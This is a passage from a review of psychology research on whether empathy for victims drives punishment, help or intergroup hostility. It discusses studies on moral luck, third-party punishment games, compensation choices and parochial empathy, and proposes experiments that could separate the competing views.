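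Wrongness and harm may also work together. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2021) reports that outrage arises when someone means to do wrong and severe harm follows, and that outrage alone, rather than anger, contempt or disgust, explains observers' punishment. This finding is hard to compare with the work of Landmann and Hess, because they counted "outraged" as one of their three words for anger.

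If sorrow and anger have partly different causes, drawing attention to the victim should increase one more than the other. Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness*, described the same acts in two ways, such as "A person is tripped by someone on the street" and "A person trips someone on the street". Across two studies, 312 participants saw faces expressing various emotions and judged whether an onlooker would be expected to react that way. They repeatedly chose sadness when the sentence began with the victim, while their answers about anger were similar for both wordings. This suggests that thinking about the victim adds sadness without adding much anger. But participants were judging what other people should feel, and a one-line description of someone being tripped is unlikely to arouse much concern.

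### Why people blame someone for an accident

An observer can condemn deliberate harm both for what the person meant to do and for what happened to the victim. When harm is accidental, nobody meant it, so any extra blame for a worse outcome has to come from the outcome itself. People do assign such blame. If two drunk drivers fall asleep at the wheel, the one who hits a person will get a much heavier penalty than the one who hits a tree. Philosophers call this *moral luck*.

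Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, propose that empathy for the victim helps explain why people blame those who cause harm by accident. The more an observer feels for someone who has been hurt, the more the observer blames whoever caused the harm, even by mistake. If they are right, empathy can lead to hostility towards a person who meant no harm.

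The first four studies tested whether more empathic people judge accidents more harshly. They do, but only slightly. In the three larger studies, with about 200, 1,000 and 220 people, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.18 in size, so differences in empathy accounted for only 2 or 3% of the differences in judgement. The remaining study found a correlation of 0.50 between how much participants thought the victims had suffered and how harshly they judged accidents, but it had only 23 data points.

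When Patil and colleagues asked participants whom they felt for, it was mainly the victim rather than the person who had caused the accident. But people who had caused accidents did get more empathy than those who had meant harm, so empathy can also work in favour of the accused.

None of this shows that empathy causes blame, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They told some participants to share the victim's pain and gave the others no instruction, which is a fairer comparison than telling people to stay objective. Those told to share the victim's pain recommended more punishment for the accident but didn't consider the act any more wrong. The difference between the effects on punishment and wrongness had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

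This is one of the few experiments in which increasing observers' feeling for a victim made them harsher towards the person responsible. However, the feeling was emotional sharing, and empathic concern might work differently. The result also fits poorly with the view that blame does the harm if blaming someone means thinking that he acted wrongly, because the instruction did not raise ratings of wrongness. It fits better if blame means holding him responsible for what happened, since an observer can think that a driver did nothing very wrong and still want him to pay for the broken leg.

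In the final study, volunteers in Italy read 36 short stories in a brain scanner, and 42 of them produced usable scans. In one story, a person puts white powder into somebody's coffee. The versions differ in whether the person believes the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it really is. The researchers had already located the brain regions that responded when each volunteer watched people in pain. When somebody in a story had been harmed, greater activity in these regions was associated with harsher judgements. In stories about accidental harm, the regions were more active when volunteers decided how much blame the person deserved than when they decided how acceptable the act was.

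The scans are weaker evidence than they seem. The regions respond to many things besides other people's pain, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge. They were also equally active when volunteers read about harmful and harmless outcomes, which would be odd if the activity reflected empathy with someone's suffering. The researchers suggest that volunteers anticipated harm even when none occurred. The volunteers' ratings also didn't show that outcomes mattered more for blame than for acceptability, which was the difference the earlier studies had found and the scans were meant to explain.

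### How mean the accused seems

Camara and colleagues tested the role of blame most directly. Their participants watched animated scenes that lasted less than two seconds and hid everyone's face, and rated how mean the accused was. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how much of the link between concern and punishment was explained by a low opinion of the accused.

The method is called *mediation analysis*. Suppose that people who feel sorrier for the victim also think the accused is meaner, and that people who think he is meaner want more punishment. Researchers first measure how strongly concern predicts the desire to punish overall, then how strongly it does so among people who consider the accused equally mean. The link that remains is called the direct effect, and the amount by which the link shrinks is the indirect effect, which operates through how mean people think he is.

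In the first study, the link for deliberate harm was 0.704 overall and 0.386 among people who thought the accused equally mean. How mean the accused seemed accounted for the other 0.317, or 45% of the total. For accidents, it accounted for 0.401 of the 0.544 total, or 74%.

| Study and type of harm | Whole link | Through meanness | Remaining link | Share through meanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, deliberate | 0.704 | 0.317 | 0.386 | 45% |
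| Study 1, accidental | 0.544 | 0.401 | 0.143 | 74% |
| Study 2, deliberate | 0.614 | 0.447 | 0.166 | 73% |
| Study 2, accidental | 0.460 | 0.347 | 0.113 | 75% |

In the second study, meanness accounted for about three-quarters of the link for both kinds of harm. Camara and colleagues describe the result for deliberate harm as "full" mediation, meaning that no direct link remained. But their table gives a remaining link of 0.166 (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.317), so a small one probably did remain. Accidents in the first study were the only case where the remaining link was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

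The researchers had also expected that people who felt for the victim would punish the accused more because they felt less sorry for him. In both studies, how mean the accused seemed helped explain the link between empathy for the victim and punishment. Once the researchers accounted for that, how sorry participants felt for him explained none of the link.

These figures match what the blame view predicts, but they can't show that concern came first, because nobody manipulated it. The calculation would give the same result if a low opinion of the accused made viewers both sorrier for the victim and keener to punish. Nobody measured anger, either.

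The remaining link also doesn't show that concern causes punishment by itself. The link could depend on anger or on how painful the blow looked. The share for deliberate harm rose from 45% to 73% between two studies that used the same task, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact percentages. Camara and colleagues didn't preregister either study, meaning they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis before seeing the data. To their credit, they reported that their prediction about sympathy for the accused had failed.

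The accident results are also hard to interpret because participants often mistook accidents for deliberate acts. When asked after each scene whether the person had acted on purpose, they recognised accidents 75% of the time in the first study but only 55.5% in the second, barely better than chance. Someone who mistakes an accident for an attack will feel sorrier for the victim, think worse of the accused and want more punishment. A mixture of people who did and didn't make that mistake could produce the whole pattern, even if empathy affected no one's judgement.

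However, it is hard to know what the wrong answers meant. Deliberate attackers got an average meanness rating of about 74 out of 100. If the 44.5% of answers that called an accident deliberate had come with ratings that high, the average for accidents would have been at least 33, even if everyone else had given zero, but it was 21. Many of the participants who answered wrongly must therefore have been unsure, careless with the question, or thinking of something milder than an attack.

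The second study also measured callousness, using a questionnaire with statements such as "The feelings of others are unimportant to me." Camara and colleagues report that callous participants favoured harsher punishment overall, the opposite of what we would expect if empathy with victims were what makes people harsh. For deliberate harm, however, concern predicted punishment less strongly among these participants.

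"Overall" may be too strong. The analysis allowed the effect of callousness to vary with concern, and judging by the published figures, the main estimate seems to describe someone who felt no concern for the victim. For someone with average concern, the effect would be less than half as large. Callousness also made no clear difference to punishment for accidents. Still, there is no sign here that callous people are lenient, and some people evidently want harsh punishment without feeling much for the victim.

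### The experiment that would settle it

To separate the two views, researchers would have to vary concern and blame independently. All participants could hear the same victim describe how someone had wronged her. Researchers would ask half of them to imagine her feelings and give the rest no instruction. Half of each group would then see clear proof that the accused hadn't done it. Participants would then decide whether to pay to make the accused lose money. For some, his loss would benefit the victim, perhaps by giving her a better chance at a prize, while for others it would do nothing for her.

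The table shows when each view predicts that extra concern will increase the harm. For the anger view, it uses the version in which concern increases anger.

| | His loss helps the victim | His loss doesn't help her |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants still blame him** | Both views predict more harm | Only the anger view predicts more harm |
| **Proof has cleared him** | Only the view that concern is enough predicts more harm | Neither view predicts more harm |

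If the story produces sorrow and anger separately, extra concern should make no difference in any of the four cases. Buffone and Poulin tested something close to the bottom-left case, because the competitor in their study had done nothing wrong and his pain helped the person in need. Most of the studies of anger and blame belong in the top row. No study has covered all four cases, so each side can cite results that the other side's experiments weren't designed to produce.

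The researchers would also need to measure how angry people are and what they think of the accused just before the decision, because anger can outlast the reason for it. If you spent an evening furious with your friend's colleague and then learned that he was on holiday the day it happened, you might still dislike him the next morning. If you harmed him then, concern alone could seem to be the cause, even though you were acting on anger left over from an accusation you no longer believed.

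## The view that concern leads mostly to help, and rarely to revenge for strangers

On both views discussed so far, people readily harm others on a victim's behalf, though the views differ on which feeling leads them to do so. Sceptics argue that people seldom avenge strangers, and that observers who feel concern for a victim usually help her if they get the chance.

Suppose you are on a train and overhear a woman you don't know describing how a colleague humiliated her. If people rarely avenge strangers, you will get off at your stop without trying to find out who he is, though you might offer her a tissue on your way out if concern leads mostly to help. Either claim could be true without the other, because you might do nothing at all, or you might comfort her and then report him.

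### Insults to oneself, a friend and a stranger

In *The Unresponsive Avenger*, Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) tested how willing people are to punish on a stranger's behalf. In five experiments, participants either received an insult from a stranger or saw a friend or another stranger receive one. They could then punish the insulter. The researchers chose a procedure from aggression research because it gave participants little reason to think they were expected to punish.

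In the five experiments combined, people who were insulted became angry and punished the insulter. People who saw a friend insulted did the same, but to a lesser degree. People who saw a stranger insulted felt a little angry and did not punish, except in one experiment. The researchers suspect that participants in that experiment punished the insulter to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders.

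A little anger on a stranger's behalf was therefore not enough to make people act. This is a problem for the view that anger leads people to harm others, unless the anger must first reach a certain strength or people also consider whether the quarrel is their business.

The results are weaker evidence about concern. An insult is a small wrong, and participants may not have felt very sorry for a stranger who received one. The comparison between friends and strangers doesn't isolate concern either. You care more about a friend, but you also owe her loyalty, expect to see her again and may take an insult to her personally.

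Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, had already found a similar difference when people were treated unfairly rather than insulted. The victims punished the person who had treated them unfairly, but the witnesses did not. The witnesses mainly envied his gain and felt little moral anger.

### What the punishment game suggests to its players

These findings conflict with results from the third-party punishment game, in which about 60% of observers gave up money to punish an unfair division. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough argue that the game's design encourages punishment. In the laboratory, a participant receives some money and learns that someone has been selfish. She can either take money away from him or do nothing. She may well conclude that the researchers are interested in punishment, and that doing nothing would make her look as if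 she didn't care about fairness.

Observers took more from the greediest players and almost nothing from those who shared equally. This doesn't help the game's defenders, because a participant who only wanted to seem fair-minded would have done the same.

In *Turning a blind eye, but not the other cheek*, Kriss, Weber and Xiao (2016) gave observers a way to avoid punishing. The observers rolled a die in private and reported the result, and the punishment went ahead only if they reported an even number. Half of them would be expected to roll an even number by chance, but only 21.7% reported one. If nobody lied in order to punish, more than half of the people who rolled an even number must have reported an odd one.

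Many observers therefore preferred not to go through with the punishment when they could avoid it without looking indifferent. But lying also saved them money. People also give less to strangers when they have a good excuse, which doesn't mean that all generosity is for show. The result also implies that about four in ten of those who rolled an even number paid, even though they could have lied without being detected.

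The game may also overstate punishment when observers have to decide in advance, as they did in Zurich, because they must guess how each division would make them feel. In a second experiment, with two separate samples, Pedersen and colleagues found that people who imagined witnessing unfairness expected to be angrier than actual witnesses were. The same problem affects every study in this field that asks people to imagine a scene and say what they would do.

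Even observers who sincerely want to punish may be acting in their own interest. According to *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, people infer how someone would treat them from how he treats others, and they punish him to deter mistreatment of themselves. If so, an observer in the game could take money from a selfish player without caring about the victim or about fairness in general.

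### Victims whom the observer values

Real fights show the same difference between friends and strangers. Researchers used interviews about 136 violent conflicts to find out what 852 witnesses had done. Only about 1% of witnesses with distant ties to those involved had intervened, compared with 54% of friends and 72% of family members or fellow gang members. Joining a fight is much more dangerous than giving up a few francs in a laboratory, which probably explains why so few strangers did it. These figures don't measure what the witnesses felt, and a gang member may join in because he will be in trouble with the others if he doesn't.

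Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough see punishing on behalf of others as an extension of defending yourself. If someone hurts your sister or your closest friend, you are likely to lose something too, and punishing him may stop him from doing it again. You have no such stake in a stranger, which in their view is why people rarely take revenge for strangers.

Calling someone a "friend" is a crude measure of how much they matter to you, since some people care more about a workmate than others do about their best friend. In *Moral violations that target more valued victims elicit more anger*, Fan, Molho and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how much people valued someone by how much money they would give up for them. They asked 847 people to think of a close friend, an acquaintance or someone they disliked, and then to choose repeatedly between money for themselves and money for that person.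 If you would give up 64 dollars so that your friend could have 75, but would not give up 79, then a dollar for her is worth about 95 cents to you.

The participants then read a story in which someone wronged the person they had in mind, for instance by stealing a wallet or slapping them. They rated how well sets of angry and disgusted faces matched their own reaction, and how much they wanted to do various things to the wrongdoer. A second study used students and more varied measures of emotion. The more participants valued the victim, the angrier they were and the more they wanted to confront the wrongdoer. Their disgust and their wish to harm the wrongdoer indirectly, for example by damaging his reputation, depended less on how much they valued the victim.

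This supports the idea that people reserve aggression on others' behalf for those who matter to them. But it also supports the view that the sceptics reject, because being willing to give up your own money so that a friend has more is very close to what psychologists mean by concern. If people who value a victim more are angrier on her behalf and keener to attack, concern may well lead to aggression on behalf of friends, whether or not it does for strangers. However, Fan and colleagues measured only what people wanted to do in an imagined situation, so the link with behaviour could be much weaker.

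It also matters for the dinner with your friend. You have never met the colleague, but you know the victim well, so you might be much more aggressive toward the colleague than participants are in experiments where everyone is a stranger.

### When observers can help instead

Most punishment games don't let observers help the victim. Leliveld, Van Dijk and Van Beest (2012) gave them that option in *Punishing and compensating others at your own expense*. Observers who saw an unfair division of money could spend their own money to reduce the divider's share or increase the victim's, or they could keep it all. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about empathic concern preferred to compensate the victim, while those who scored low preferred to punish the divider. *Helping or punishing strangers* later found the same pattern when people made such decisions repeatedly.

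Many people will both compensate a victim and punish the offender if they can. In *Punitive versus compensatory reactions to injustice* (2011), Lotz, Okimoto and colleagues found that observers spent more on compensation than on punishment, but most spent something on each. The researchers also varied whether the victim knew about the unfair division. Empathy mattered only when the victim knew, while anger was associated with intervening in either case. That is what one would expect if concern responds to a person's distress, which an unaware victim would not feel, and anger responds to the injustice.

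*Prosocial consequences of third-party anger* (Van Doorn, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed figures. In the first study, 122 Dutch students wrote about either a time they had been angry or an ordinary day. They then imagined watching Mark keep 60 of 100 euros and give Rick the other 40. They had 50 imaginary euros, and each one they spent would either add three to Rick's money or remove three from Mark's. In another study, 88 German students made a similar decision with five real euros, after learning that one person had taken all ten euros belonging to another.

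| What observers did | Angry memory | Ordinary day | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only compensated the victim | 14 | 17 | 28 |
| Only punished the accused | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Did both | 27 | 15 | 34 |
| Did neither | 21 | 23 | 22 |
| Total | 63 | 59 | 88 |

Hardly anyone punished without also helping. But 38 of the 88 students playing for real money punished, even though they could have spent all of it on the victim. On average they spent 1.14 euros on compensation and 0.75 on punishment, so they preferred to help but were also quite willing to punish.

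In a further study by van Doorn and colleagues, people could compensate the victim or punish the offender, but not both, and the results looked very different. Of 95 students who imagined Mark keeping 80 euros, 40% compensated Rick, 7.4% punished Mark and the rest kept their money. Because the students could choose only what they wanted most, some who compensated Rick may also have wanted to punish Mark. The low rate of punishment therefore doesn't show that observers had little interest in it.

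Angry students spent more on compensating the victim than the others did (4.49 euros against 2.51), but not clearly more on punishment (2.46 against 1.80). Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that anger can motivate kindness. The difference in compensation depends heavily on three students who spent unusually large sums. Without them, its p-value rises from 0.029 to 0.079, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Even the angry students kept 43 of their 50 imaginary euros, so neither the desire to help nor the desire to punish was very strong.

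The same study also measured trait concern, which was significantly linked to compensation (standardised coefficient 0.20, p = 0.032) but not to punishment (0.15, p = 0.106). The two coefficients are much too close to distinguish in a study of this size, so the difference in significance is not good evidence that concern leads only to help.

People may also prefer compensation partly because it makes them look good. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* reports 24 studies with 21,296 participants, in which people who compensated victims gained a better reputation than those who punished offenders. Even participants who would rather punish preferred a partner who compensates. The sceptics say that observers punish in the laboratory to look good, but if compensating looks even better, the same doubt applies to the evidence that observers would rather help.

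### Where the observer's attention goes

Hu, Fiedler and Weber (2019), in *What drives the (un)empathic bystander to intervene?*, used eye tracking to see what observers attend to as they decide whether to intervene. The 47 participants saw many real divisions of money made by other people. In each round they had ten euros and could help the victim, punish the person who had made the division or keep the money. Each euro they spent either added three euros to the victim's payoff or took three from the divider's, so neither option was cheaper. The instructions avoided the words "help" and "punish".

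The researchers expected people high in trait concern to look more at the victim's payoffs and therefore choose to help. Both the share of looks at those payoffs and the decision to intervene varied with trait concern. This fits the idea that concerned people notice the victim's loss more, though people also look longer at whatever they already intend to act on.

Participants made the first set of decisions without guidance. In the later sets, Hu and colleagues told them to focus on either the victim's feelings or the fairness of the other person's conduct. An earlier experiment by David, Hu and colleagues (2017) had found that focusing on the victim's feelings made observers more willing to help, while focusing on fairness made them more willing to punish. Unexpectedly, highly empathic participants in the new study became more likely to punish when told to focus on fairness.

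This is a serious problem for the claim that concern leads mostly to help. These participants could have helped the victim at the same price, and they were the people earlier studies had found to prefer helping. The sample was small, and Hu and colleagues had not expected the result, so it needs repeating. If it is right, what your friend emphasizes could affect what you do. You might want to comfort her if she spent the evening describing how she felt, but write to the manager if she spent it describing how he read out her sentences.

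Gummerum and colleagues found that the effect of anger also depends on its focus. In the experiment described earlier, the angry participants, who punished unequal divisions more, had written about something that made them furious. When other participants could only compensate the victim, angry people gave less than those in a neutral mood if the division was very unfair. In a third experiment, people angry about somebody else's suffering compensated more than people angry on their own account.

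An angry person may become stingier or more generous towards a victim, depending partly on whether the anger includes thoughts of someone suffering. This could explain why van Doorn and colleagues got the opposite result. They asked students to recall a time they were angry, and some may have remembered an injustice to somebody else. The effects that Gummerum and colleagues found in their first two experiments disappeared when participants played Tetris for three minutes before deciding. Anger unrelated to the decision seems to have influenced it only while participants kept their attention on the anger.

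### Observers who punish

In a study of social rejection, people did punish on behalf of a stranger. For *Third-Party Punishment Following Observed Social Rejection*, Dimitroff, Harrod and colleagues had 83 young adults record short videos about their morning routines. Each participant then watched two similar videos, supposedly by other participants, and read one speaker's verdict on the other's attractiveness, intelligence, suitability as a friend and similar matters. The verdict was either very favourable or harsher than a one-minute video could justify.

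The participants then set how loud a noise each speaker would hear after a mistake in a memory game. They also divided ten dollars among the speakers and themselves. After a harsh verdict, they gave the rejecter louder noise and less money than the victim. Participants who felt upset with the rejecter treated the two more differently. How sorry participants felt for the victim did not predict their behaviour. Those who said they had a history of being bullied showed the largest difference in noise.

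Dimitroff and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment never made participants choose between helping and punishing. Their analyses compared how participants treated two people, and a participant could increase the difference by being harsh to the rejecter or kind to the victim. The study therefore does not establish the claim in the university press office's headline, *Bystanders may be more likely to punish bullies than help victims* (University of Chicago), which would contradict most of the studies that offer a choice.

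The evidence for punishment is clearer when we compare a harsh judge with a favourable one. The harsh judge got louder noise, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. He also got somewhat less money (p = 0.06). Participants typically rated the believability of the set-up at 3 out of 7, or "slightly believable".

We also can't safely conclude that sorrow played no part. Participants reported their feelings after they had set the noise and divided the money, so some may have inferred from their own harshness that they were upset. Feeling sorry and feeling upset were also strongly related (a correlation of 0.52), so the researchers analysed them separately. We therefore don't know whether these participants' anger came partly from their sorrow, as it would if concern caused anger.

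These participants punished someone on a stranger's behalf, while those in *The Unresponsive Avenger* did not. Dimitroff and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that their participants had seen the victim on video and that the rejection was personal and severe. Another likely reason is that participants had to decide how loud a noise to inflict each time the rejecter made a mistake, and they gave up nothing by inflicting it.

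Observers also favoured a harsh response in *Fairness violations elicit greater punishment on behalf of others than for oneself* (FeldmanHall, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, 2014). When victims of an unfair division could compensate themselves, they usually did so without punishing the other person, even when punishment was free. Observers deciding for a victim moved towards the most punitive option, which swapped the two players' shares. The victim gained a lot from the swap, so the observers may have chosen it out of concern, revenge or both.

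Pfattheicher, Sassenrath and Keller (2019) disagree most directly with the sceptics. In *Compassion Magnifies Third-Party Punishment*, they conclude that people who feel compassion for a victim punish the offender more. This need not contradict what Leliveld and colleagues found, because a person who would rather help may still punish when she feels strongly about a victim and has no better way to respond.

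### Why the results differ

How often observers punish on a stranger's behalf depends a good deal on their options. If they can only punish, anyone who wants to do something for the victim has to punish or give up. If they must choose between punishment and compensation, most choose compensation, and we can't tell whether they would have liked to punish too. If they can do both, about a third to more than half punish, depending on the study, and most of those who punish also help the victim. A claim about how often people take revenge for strangers therefore means little unless we know what else they could have done.

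Whether people step in or punish for a stranger also depends on what they stand to lose. Strangers rarely intervene in a violent fight, and many observers avoid paying for punishment when they can blame a die. In Cairo's experiments, most people did not punish for a stranger once they had to give something up. In the rejection study, by contrast, participants gave up nothing by using noise, and could even profit from punishing with money because they could keep whatever they withheld from the rejecter.

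Compensation is unusually attractive in these games because money can almost perfectly undo an unfair division of money. Many other wrongs are harder to undo. In *Retributive versus compensatory justice*, Van Prooijen (2010) found that observers of criminal offences generally preferred punishment to compensation, although those who felt emotionally close to the victim were more likely to compensate. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the preference for helping may not extend far beyond the games. If a colleague has humiliated your friend in front of her team, you can console her, but you can't make the team forget. You may also think he will do it again unless somebody stops him, in which case punishing him could be a way of helping her.

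The studies also differ in the kind of concern they examine. Leliveld and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured it as a trait. Someone who usually feels for people in trouble may also feel for the accused, and so be reluctant to hurt him. Experiments that induce concern focus it on one victim, which gives participants no particular reason to be lenient towards anyone else. Trait concern could therefore make people gentler overall even if sudden sympathy for one person makes them harsher towards her enemy. Both Leliveld and Pfattheicher could then be right, and personality questionnaires would be a poor way to predict how people react to a moving story.

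### Finding out whether help replaces punishment

To learn whether concern increases punishment when people could just as easily help, researchers would have to vary how much participants care about a victim while keeping the offence the same. Asking participants to imagine her feelings, the usual method, adds too little to the concern they already feel. It might work better to tell half of them something sad about her that is unrelated to the offence, such as that her mother has just died. Making the offence more damaging would not work, because that could also increase moral outrage.

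Some participants would then be able only to punish, while others could punish, help or do both. The second group would need a separate sum for each purpose, so that a generous person didn't run out of money for punishment. A euro spent on help would have to benefit the victim as much as a euro spent on punishment harmed the accused. Participants would have to be allowed to keep whatever they didn't spend, with no hint that the researchers hoped they would spend it.

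If extra concern increased punishment only when participants couldn't help the victim, the sceptics would be right that concerned people punish because they have no alternative. If it increased punishment just as much when participants could help, the chance to help would not protect the accused. The researchers could also tell some participants that the accused and the victim would never meet again. If concern increased punishment only when the two were going to meet, participants would probably be punishing to protect the victim.

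None of the studies described here does all of this. Van Doorn and colleagues let people help and punish with real money but did not vary participants' concern for the victim. Hu and colleagues directed participants' attention to the victim's feelings and made helping and punishing cost the same. But participants had to choose one or the other in each round, so we can't tell how many who helped the victim would also have paid to punish the person who treated her unfairly.

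## Whether feeling for one's own group makes people hostile to another

People in experiments seldom avenge strangers, but those strangers usually have no connection with the observer. In a conflict between groups, a victim you have never met may still belong to your group, because she shares your religion, your party or your football club. You may then feel hostile toward the person who hurt her and also toward the many members of the other group who did nothing to her.

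Hostility toward another group could come from feeling a lot for one's own group, feeling little for the other, or both. Teaching people to be more empathic should help make peace if the problem is a lack of feeling for the other group, but it could make the conflict worse if feeling for one's own group causes some of the hostility, as Bloom believes.

### Two equally empathic people

Psychologists call a person's own group the *in-group* and another group the *out-group*. *Parochial empathy* is a person's empathy for the in-group minus their empathy for the out-group. Suppose two supporters of the same party read about people from their own party and the rival one who have lost their jobs, and rate from 0 to 100 how bad they feel for each person. Each supporter's parochial empathy is their average rating for people from their own party minus their average rating for people from the rival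 party.

| | Own party | Rival party | Average | Parochial empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Ben | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 |

A questionnaire about feeling for people in general might give Anna and Ben the same score, even though the gap between Ben's feeling for his own group and his feeling for the other group is five times as large as Anna's. If hostility depends on that gap, Ben is likely to be more hostile than Anna.

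Someone who gave her own party 50 and the rival party 0 would have the same gap as Ben, although she feels much less for her own side than he does. Researchers therefore have to examine the two scores separately to learn whether hostility comes from too much feeling for one group or too little for the other.

Studies also measure different feelings. *The enemy as animal*, a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, asked people how much compassion they felt for Palestinians and for Israelis who had suffered in it. Other studies ask how good or bad people feel about somebody's luck, which is closer to emotional sharing.

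People can feel more empathy for their own group than for another even when the groups have existed for only a few minutes. In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) recruited Americans online and randomly assigned them to one of two teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers. They told participants that each member of the first team to solve 100 problems would win a dollar. Participants then read about good and bad things that had happened to members of both teams, such as sitting in gum on a park bench, and rated how they felt about each.

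In the first experiment, participants who read only about the events felt 11.3 points more for their own team than for their rivals on a 100-point scale. Neither team had wronged the other, so a gap can exist without past grievances. The gap varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 17.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of these participants felt at least as much for their rivals as for their teammates.

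Feeling less sympathy for a rival is also different from wishing him harm. According to *Empathy During Crises*, this bias can turn into *counter-empathy* when groups compete, in which people enjoy the other side's pain and dislike its pleasure. Counter-empathy is much closer to hostility than reduced sympathy is.

### Americans, Hungarians and Greeks

The most direct test used real groups. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. They measured participants' trait concern and their feelings about each group's fortunes and misfortunes, then compared these scores with participants' willingness to help the out-group and to accept harm to it.

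In all three samples, empathy for the in-group and empathy for the out-group had separate and opposite effects. People who felt more empathy for the out-group were more willing to help it and less willing to accept harm to it. Among people with equal empathy for the out-group, those who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the out-group and more willing to accept harm to it. Both results remained after the researchers accounted for trait concern.

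On this evidence, hostility comes from both sources. Most people would expect the result for the out-group, but the result for the in-group is more surprising. It can be explained without assuming that feeling for one's own side does any harm.

Suppose that Ben and Dora both give the rival party 40, but Ben gives his own party 90 and Dora gives hers 40. Ben may feel more for his own side, or he may tend to give high ratings on every slider, in which case his 40 expresses less sympathy than hers. His high in-group score would then predict hostility only because it indicates that his out-group score overstates his sympathy. Controlling for trait concern removes some of this problem, but people may use a general questionnaire differently from a slider about Germans.

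The results also can't establish that empathy came first. People who already dislike the other group may refuse to feel for its members, and those who see an enemy as less than human feel less when he suffers. Pride in one's nation could both increase sympathy for compatriots and reduce willingness to help foreigners. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to change how much people feel for their own group and see whether they then treated the other group differently.

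Endorsing passive harm is also weaker than aggression, because the harm comes from failing to act and endorsing it is only an opinion. Pacific Standard's *The Many Sides of Empathy* gives the example of refusing aid that would help prevent a terrorist attack. Someone who thinks a government should refuse such aid might never commit violence themselves. Still, opinions of this kind can matter a lot when millions of voters hold them, such as when a country is deciding whether to admit refugees.

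Lu and McKeown (2018) studied punishment, which is closer to aggression, in *The effects of empathy, perceived injustice and group identity on altruistic preferences*. They found that people high in concern tended to punish unfair out-group members more than they compensated in-group victims. Leliveld and colleagues had found the opposite preference among concerned people when nobody's group was mentioned. Group membership could have this effect because concerned people care more about a victim from their own side, or because they feel less restraint towards an offender from the other.

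### Sympathy for political opponents

Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) make the strongest claim about concern and political hostility in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*. In a large national survey of Americans, people with higher trait concern differed more in how they felt about their own party and the opposing one. In an experiment, students read about a campus protest against a political speaker. Those high in concern were more biased by party. They were more willing to stop a speaker from the other party, and more amused when protesters hurt a bystander who had come to hear him.

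The amusement is the most worrying part, because a person who only cared more about her own side would have no reason to be amused. The survey is less informative about hostility, since a large difference in how people feel about the parties can come from loving their own. In both studies the concern was a trait that people already had, so something else about them, such as a strong attachment to politics, could explain some of the pattern.

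In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, Casey, Vanman and Barlow (2023) examined whether the gap in empathy between political allies and opponents comes more from extra empathy for allies or from reduced empathy for opponents. Across four studies, 4,737 people in the United States and Britain read about someone suffering a misfortune unrelated to politics, such as a sprained ankle. The person was a political ally, an opponent or someone whose politics weren't mentioned. The last condition provides a baseline that most studies of parochial empathy lack.

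In the first study, 549 Americans rated their concern for the sufferer from 0 to 10.

| Sufferer | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 6.74 | 6.65 |
| Politics not mentioned | 6.41 | 6.53 |
| Opponent | 4.77 | 5.95 |

Participants felt hardly more concern for allies than for people without a political label. Nearly all of the gap between allies and opponents came from feeling less for opponents, and only the liberals' drop was statistically reliable. Participants may have assumed that an unlabelled person shared their politics, which would make the extra feeling for allies look too small. Even so, party loyalty seems to reduce sympathy for the other side much more than it adds sympathy for one's own, which favours the view that the problem is a lack of feeling for the out-group.

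Liberals also tend to describe themselves as more empathic than conservatives do, which shows again that general and parochial empathy can be very different. An earlier study of empathy for injured protesters in the United States, Israel and Germany found no such asymmetry. Liberals felt more empathy than conservatives did for everyone, and both sides reduced their empathy for opponents by the same amount.

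Casey and colleagues explain the gap partly by moral judgement, because participants thought their opponents were worse people and felt less concern for them. This resembles the view that blame causes the harm, except that here people are blamed for belonging to a group. In the first study, however, expecting to dislike the opponent explained about twice as much of liberals' lower concern as judging him immoral did. Participants also rated his morality and their own feelings in the same sitting, so either could have influenced the other.

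Participants in this study showed little hostility, even toward sufferers they felt less sympathy for. They rated whether they would avoid the sufferer and whether he deserved what had happened, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5. On average, liberals rejected both ideas, though less firmly for a conservative (−2.08) than for a fellow liberal (−3.56).

### Helping one side without hurting the other

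Researchers who study war have asked whether people can care about their own nation or tribe without being hostile to others, as parents can love their own children without hating anybody else's. According to their best-known theory, *parochial altruism*, generosity within groups and aggression between them may have developed together, because groups whose members would make sacrifices for one another won more fights.

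Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, set out the possibilities in an equation for how satisfied a person is with an outcome:

satisfaction = own payoff + α × in-group member's payoff + γ × out-group member's payoff

The number α is how much a person cares about someone in the in-group, and γ is how much they care about someone in the out-group. If γ is positive but smaller than α, the person prefers the in-group but still wishes the out-group well. If γ is zero, the person is indifferent to the out-group. The person is pleased by the out-group's loss only if γ is negative, and this pleasure is what people usually mean by hatred. Caring a lot about the in-group, which is a high α, does not imply a negative γ.

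The researchers estimated these preferences by asking people to divide money. In one set of choices, people divided it between themselves and a member of their own group. In another, they divided it between a member of their own group and a member of the other group, and got nothing themselves. The second set avoids a problem in earlier studies, in which a selfish person gave nothing to anybody and so appeared to treat both groups equally.

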